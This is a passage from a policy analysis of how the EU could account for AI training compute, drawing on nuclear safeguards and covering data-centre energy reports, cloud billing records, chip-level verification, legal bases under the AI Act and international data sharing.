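Baker's 2023 study is useful mainly as a warning that even a good balance could miss secret facilities. He found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under those safeguards, and inspections did not reveal them. Iraq ran part of its weapons programme in buildings next to sites that inspectors visited.

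A compute balance limited to known data centres would have the same gap. If a company moved 10,000 chips to an unlisted building, the accounts for its remaining chips could still balance. Inspectors therefore can't rely on a balance until somebody has checked the list of sites and the number of chips at each.

Baker describes how declared chips could be checked against the chips that exist, mostly with methods from nuclear inspections. Owners would report the location and serial number of each advanced chip. Inspectors would ask to see randomly chosen ones, search for unlisted chips, and watch the factories for undeclared production. An operator might claim that a requested chip had left the previous day, so each site would have to keep a chip for a minimum period after it arrived. These checks would establish where the chips are and whether anyone has tampered with them, but not what they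 computed. For that, Baker relies on methods such as Shavit's.

Inspections need not be prohibitively expensive. The IAEA carried out about 2,900 a year in 2019 and 2020, and Baker estimated that the world had between 100 and 1,000 large data centres, only some of which held advanced AI chips. He estimated that interrupting the data centres' work would cost about 0.006% of world output, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections. He calls these calculations extremely rough, and the number of data centres has grown since. His optimism also depends on researchers first developing secure and affordable ways to check the hardware. Baker did most of the study as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, and he cites Shavit's paper for the technical feasibility of the checks, so the two papers do not independently support each other.

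In three of the four countries where the IAEA investigated undeclared facilities, the investigation began mainly or entirely with information from national intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after the 1991 Gulf War. Like the IAEA in most of these cases, the AI Office would depend on others, in its case employees, suppliers or governments, to tell it about an unlisted data centre.

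Nuclear inspection also grew in stages. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and similar installations, and governments later extended them to all declared facilities. After the discovery of Iraq's programme, the IAEA found that its existing agreements allowed it to take environmental samples and demand design information earlier, and it soon began doing both. Wider access to undeclared sites required a new protocol that each country had to ratify, which took years longer and left some countries outside. The AI Office could likewise ask providers for measured compute totals under its present powers, but it would need new legislation to obtain an inventory of chips from companies that only own data centres.

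## What would have to be added: facility reports, cloud records and hardware checks

The Commission already receives yearly reports on large data centres in the EU, but it collects them to measure how efficiently the sites use energy and water. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires the reports, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details. If these reports showed where AI chips were, the AI Office would have the beginnings of an inventory.

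### What the data-centre database records

The duty applies to data centres whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kW. If an AI chip draws 1.25 kW, including its share of the server and network, a 500 kW site could hold 400 chips. At a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s each and 40% utilisation, they would take about two years to perform 10^25 FLOP. The size limit therefore fits the AI Act's threshold fairly well, but it will fit less well as hardware improves. Chips three times as fast at the same power would take about eight months.

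Smaller sites can still train smaller models. Training BLOOM, an open-source language model, used about 3,600 kWh a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is an average of 150 kW, well under the limit, but the whole run took only 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about 6% of the threshold.

By 15 May each year, the operator reports on the previous calendar year. The report lists the site's owner and operator, its municipality and the month it opened. It also covers installed power demand, floor area, the energy used by the whole site and by the IT equipment alone, water, waste heat and renewable energy. The operator must keep a record of its measuring devices and their locations for at least ten years.

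The facility reports have no field for how many AI chips the site holds, who its customers are or what the machines computed. The closest field is a performance score for servers, which operators can look up in a table of part numbers for central processors. AI chips are separate from the central processor, so a server with eight of them might score about the same as a server with none. Operators can also leave out servers installed before June 2024.

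The energy figure is more useful. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 10 million chip-hours to train, which at 1.25 kW per chip is 12.5 GWh. If the company said it had trained the model at a site whose IT equipment used only 5 GWh that year, the claim would be false. But a site that used 110 GWh might have run 10,000 AI chips all year or hosted ordinary websites. The report therefore gives an upper limit on the site's AI computing but no lower limit.

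The operator of a colocation data centre may not know what is in the building either, because customers install their own machines and the operator sells them space, power and cooling. The regulation lets the operator collect figures from these customers through an anonymous internal system. An inventory of AI chips would need a reporting duty on the chips' owners as well as on operators.

The Commission has access to every site's figures, so on a literal reading the AI Office could consult the database now. Operators might object that they supplied the figures for a sustainability rating. The regulation does not specify whether the Commission may use them for anything else.

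In March 2026 the European Commission's draft revision, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), proposed a public label for each data centre, similar to the energy labels on refrigerators. It would exempt sites used exclusively for defence and civil protection. Operators of unfinished sites could report their planned figures voluntarily, whereas Euratom requires a preliminary declaration of every planned nuclear plant.

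The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026) add no field for AI chips. They remove the figures on data traffic and give each site's location as a region instead of a municipality. The labels would at least show outsiders who operates each site and how large it is. But the top size category starts at 10 MW, so a site with 10,000 AI chips would be in the same category as one with 100,000.

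A second draft, from July 2026, would make operators measure the IT equipment's energy use at each rack, according to Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026). Racks of AI chips usually draw far more power than ordinary ones, so the readings could show which racks to check. The database would apparently still receive only the site's total. The draft leaves the question of auditing the reports to a review due by the end of 2028. In July it still needed approval from the member states and the Parliament.

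To turn the database into an inventory of AI chips, the EU would have to add the number, type and owner of the chips at each site, and require a report whenever a large batch arrives or leaves. The AI Office would then know where the chips were, but not what they had computed.

### The American cluster rule and the EU's cloud proposal

The US executive order of October 2023 set a much higher threshold for reporting clusters. Companies had to report a cluster if it exceeded 10^20 operations per second and its network was faster than 100 gigabits per second. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the computing threshold equals 100,000 chips, ten times as many as the company in the example used.

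An EU rule would need a lower limit, because even 1,000 chips could complete a training run at the AI Act's threshold in under ten months. But the network condition is worth copying, because chips that train one model together normally need fast connections. This helps distinguish a training cluster from a hall of unrelated servers, which can't be done from an electricity figure.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* treats the order as proof that such reporting is administratively workable, which is generous given that the rule lasted less than fifteen months. The paper acknowledges that nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to evade the rule.

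The obvious place for a new EU reporting duty would be the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which the European Commission proposed on 3 June 2026. Its main aims are to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years and reduce dependence on foreign cloud companies. One chapter provides for the Commission and the member states to collect information on computing resources, data-centre capacity and expected demand in order to spot shortages, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). National totals would be enough for that purpose, but they would not help the AI Office check a particular training run.

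The proposal would also require independent audits of cloud companies that want recognition at one of the three higher levels of "sovereignty". The audits would cover matters such as foreign control and the location of a company's staff and equipment. Recognition would be voluntary and mainly useful for winning public-sector customers, and the auditors would have no reason to examine how much compute a private customer had used.

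Parliament and the Council can still change the text. The two members leading Parliament's work presented a draft report on 11 November 2026, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). Their priorities were more infrastructure, a common sovereignty framework and investment in European companies. An amendment that added a count of AI chips and gave the AI Office access to it would be short, but it would fit poorly in a law meant to make data centres easier to build.

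### Records that cloud companies already keep

Many AI developers rent their chips to avoid buying and maintaining their own infrastructure, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) explains. The cloud company records the chip-hours it bills, the type of chip, the network between the chips and the power they drew. Lennart Heim and several co-authors have proposed using such records for regulation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, which summarises their work, rates the records as available now.

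Under proposals modelled on banking, a cloud company would check who ultimately owns a large customer, who runs it and what it wants the chips for. Janet Egan and Heim propose that the company count each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the regulatory threshold.

With chips that peak at 10^15 FLOP/s, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes at least 2.8 million chip-hours. The cloud company could therefore prepare a report when a customer reached 1.4 million chip-hours and send it at 2.8 million. A developer using 10,000 chips would reach 2.8 million in less than 12 days. In the earlier timetable, in which training started on 2 March and the notification was due by 15 March, the cloud company's report could reach the AI Office before the notification.

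Many reports would be about customers who had not trained any models, because 320 chips answering chatbot questions all year would also use 2.8 million chip-hours. Software can help to distinguish training from this kind of use. In one test, classifiers used signs such as power use and network traffic to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

That accuracy is less useful when few customers are training large models. Suppose the AI Office receives reports on 1,000 customers, ten of whom are training large models, and the software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would flag nine or ten of the trainers and about 50 of the others, so roughly five in six flags would be wrong. Nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work.

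A customer could also divide a run among several cloud companies. The AI Office could add up the usage if every cloud company in the EU reported to it and identified the customer's real owner, but it would miss any part of the run on chips rented outside the EU. Splitting a frontier run is still difficult. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections. Even with a trillion training tokens, a model of that size would take only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

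No EU law yet requires cloud companies to report their customers' computing use to the AI Office. Such reports would give the office a figure that did not come from the AI model's provider. According to the European Commission, three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, so a reporting duty on a few firms would cover most rented computing in Europe. It would not cover developers that train on their own chips.

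### Checks on the chips themselves

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 technical and administrative mechanisms by how close they are to use. These are the ones most relevant to a compute account:

| Mechanism | What it would record | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site electricity meter | Large, steady power use | Available now for rough detection |
| Physical inspection | Which chips are on site | Available now |
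| Chip register | Each chip's owner, from factory to scrapping | Some engineering needed |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Some engineering needed, if done in software |
| Meter on the chip | Operations performed | Research needed |
| Proof of training | Whether a training record is genuine | Research needed |

One researcher assigned the ratings from his own reading of the published literature, without a panel of experts. Electricity metering may deserve a lower rating, because he found no published study of how often other heavy computing is mistaken for AI training.

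The location check measures how long a chip takes to reply to a trusted server. The server sends a request that only that chip can answer. No signal travels faster than light, so if the answer returns within a thousandth of a second, the chip is at most 150 km away. A network of several dozen servers might cost less than a million dollars to set up and run for several years. It would let the AI Office check an inventory without visiting every site.

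An on-chip meter would be the most useful addition for compute accounting. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and the owner can access them through the chip's control software. One proposed alternative is a separate processor, sealed in a tamper-resistant case, that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. Another is to spread 10,000 tiny security circuits across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, they would take up about 0.5% of an H100, but according to the paper, it is doubtful that circuits this small could also resist physical attack.

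Neither design has a working prototype. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years until enough of the new chips are in use. On that estimate, if chip companies started at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Governments can impose such a design only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. According to the paper, that period will probably end between about 2032 and 2036.

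The AI Office might not need to wait, because it deals mostly with companies rather than rival governments. For companies, it may be enough that tampering costs more than complying or leaves traces. The paper suggests adapting the existing counters for domestic regulation where companies cooperate. The EU could require providers to save the readings during training and hand them over on request. A company that altered them would find it hard to claim that its false notification was an honest mistake.

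Compute accounting only requires taking readings from chips, but some designs also let an authority slow down or disable a chip remotely. Governments that import their chips are likely to resist these designs, since the United States would hold most of that power.

### Whether an internal-market law can carry inspections

Euratom's power to inspect is in its founding treaty, so an operator cannot argue that the Community had no right to create that power. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the sake of the internal market. A company that opposed inspections of data centres could argue before the Court of Justice that they do not serve that purpose.

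In 2000 the Court annulled a directive that banned most tobacco advertising, because the article gives the EU no general power to regulate the market and parts of the ban did nothing to help trade. An amendment to count Europe's chips purely for security reasons could be challenged on similar grounds, especially because national security remains the member states' responsibility.

EU internal-market laws already provide for inspections. The European Securities and Markets Authority, an EU agency, supervises credit-rating companies under an internal-market regulation and may inspect them without warning. The EU's 2001 directive on medicines, adopted on the same legal basis, required national authorities to inspect drug manufacturers repeatedly, whether or not they suspected a violation. In both cases, though, the inspected company supplies the regulated product or service.

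An AI Act amendment could probably follow this pattern and let the AI Office check a provider's notification by visiting the places where the provider trains models for the EU market, including rented data centres. The internal market argument for this is reasonable, because a provider that hides a training run avoids costs that its honest competitors bear. The amendment would need to go further than Article 75a, which only covers inspections of AI systems at the company's own premises.

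Routine visits to every data centre would be harder to defend. Most sites above 500 kW may hold no large AI cluster, and the Court would ask whether a written report would be enough. The amendment could address this by limiting visits to sites above a certain number of AI chips, with more frequent visits to the largest sites.

The Court's rulings on telephone and internet data are a useful precedent for cloud records. In 2009 it accepted the internal market as the basis for a directive that required telecommunications companies to store records of their customers' communications. But in 2014 it struck the directive down because storing everybody's data interfered disproportionately with privacy. Reports on the few customers who use millions of chip-hours would be much less intrusive, particularly as most of them are companies.

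The Commission might be able to add the number of AI chips at each site to data centre reporting without a new law. The Energy Efficiency Directive empowers it to adopt rules for rating the sustainability of data centres, and the planned review will consider indicators of how efficiently IT equipment uses energy. A chip count might qualify as part of such an indicator, but customers' names and details of training runs would not.

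If the internal market proved too narrow a legal basis, the EU could turn to Article 352 of the same treaty, which allows it to act where no other article gives it the necessary powers. But the Council would have to agree unanimously, whereas an ordinary amendment to the AI Act needs only a qualified majority there and Parliament's approval.

### Objections to a register of compute

Data-centre operators will object to the cost first. The European Data Centre Association, which represents them, wants the new cloud law to rely on existing reports to avoid extra paperwork, according to Data Centre & Network News' *EUDCA welcomes European cloud and AI plans*. The Commission is also moving towards shorter forms, and dropped the traffic figures partly because some operators struggled to supply them. Three more fields in an existing form would cost little, since companies presumably keep lists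 of chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Inspections and new hardware would cost much more, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* does not estimate how much.

A second complaint is that reporting could expose trade secrets. The existing reports have already caused difficulties over confidentiality, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label*. A competitor could infer how large a company's next model will be from the number of chips it has ordered. The database partly addresses this by keeping the figures for individual sites confidential and publishing averages for a category only if it contains at least three data centres. Chip counts could have the same protection if they stayed off the new public labels.

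Confidentiality rules do not prevent theft, however, and a central list of Europe's AI clusters would attract spies and saboteurs. The largest sites are hard to hide anyway because they need building permits and grid connections. The sensitive information is in the details, and the AI Office would not have to hold all of them. Owners could keep the serial numbers themselves and file only a digital fingerprint of the list, which would reveal nothing by itself but would let an inspector check whether the list had been changed since filing.

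The objection that companies would leave is harder to answer, because any duty on European data centres gives them one more reason to train elsewhere. The European Commission says the shortage of data centres already forces European businesses to send important work to foreign infrastructure. A short reporting form is unlikely to decide where anyone builds a data centre, because electricity prices and permits matter much more. But even if no company moved, an EU register would miss most of the largest training runs, which probably already take place outside the EU.

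The remedy is to place part of the duty on the provider, as the AI Act already does. A provider that wanted to sell a large model in the EU would have to supply invoices or meter readings from wherever it trained the model, including sites outside Europe that a register of European buildings would miss. The AI Office could not inspect the training site, but it could reject a figure submitted without outside evidence.

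Some critics would rather spend the money on testing what models can do. Computer scientist Sara Hooker calls fixed compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Even a perfect compute account would do nothing about dangerous models trained with little compute.

Defenders of compute records reply that evaluators can test only the models they know about. A cloud report might reveal a large model months before release, or one that a company keeps for its own use. This is a good argument for records that need little staff time, such as chip counts and cloud reports, but a weak one for hiring inspectors, who would compete with the evaluators for the same budget. If the AI Office could hire only ten more specialists, it would do better to have them test models than visit data centres.

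### Whether an international body could use the records

Euratom shares its records with the IAEA under an agreement that the two organisations and the member states without nuclear weapons signed in 1973. No such agreement exists for AI. If governments set up an international body to monitor large training runs, the Commission would need a legal basis for passing on what providers had told it.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. They may share it with regulatory authorities of countries outside the EU if this is necessary and a confidentiality arrangement guarantees adequate protection. The Commission could therefore share a notification with a British or American regulator on these conditions. Read literally, the exception does not cover international organisations, because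 they are not authorities of any country.

The same article requires the authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. But compute accounting depends on comparing one year with the next, and an international inspector might want to examine a notification long after the AI Office had finished with it. Euratom's rules instead set a minimum time for keeping records.

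The EU could overcome both obstacles by concluding an international agreement, which would bind its institutions and take precedence over the AI Act. The agreement would have to specify which records the body could see, how long each side would keep them and who would be liable for a leak. It would also have to cover the data-centre database, whose confidentiality rule has no exception for foreign or international bodies.

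Until then, the Commission could publish totals, such as the number of notified runs and, if it collected them, the number of AI chips in each member state. Heim and his co-authors suggest another option, which is to copy the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Its members apply common standards and review one another's work. Reviewers could examine how the AI Office checks a notification without taking the company's figures back to their own countries. This would not be enough for an IAEA-style inspectorate, which would need to compare data on individual sites and training runs with its own findings.
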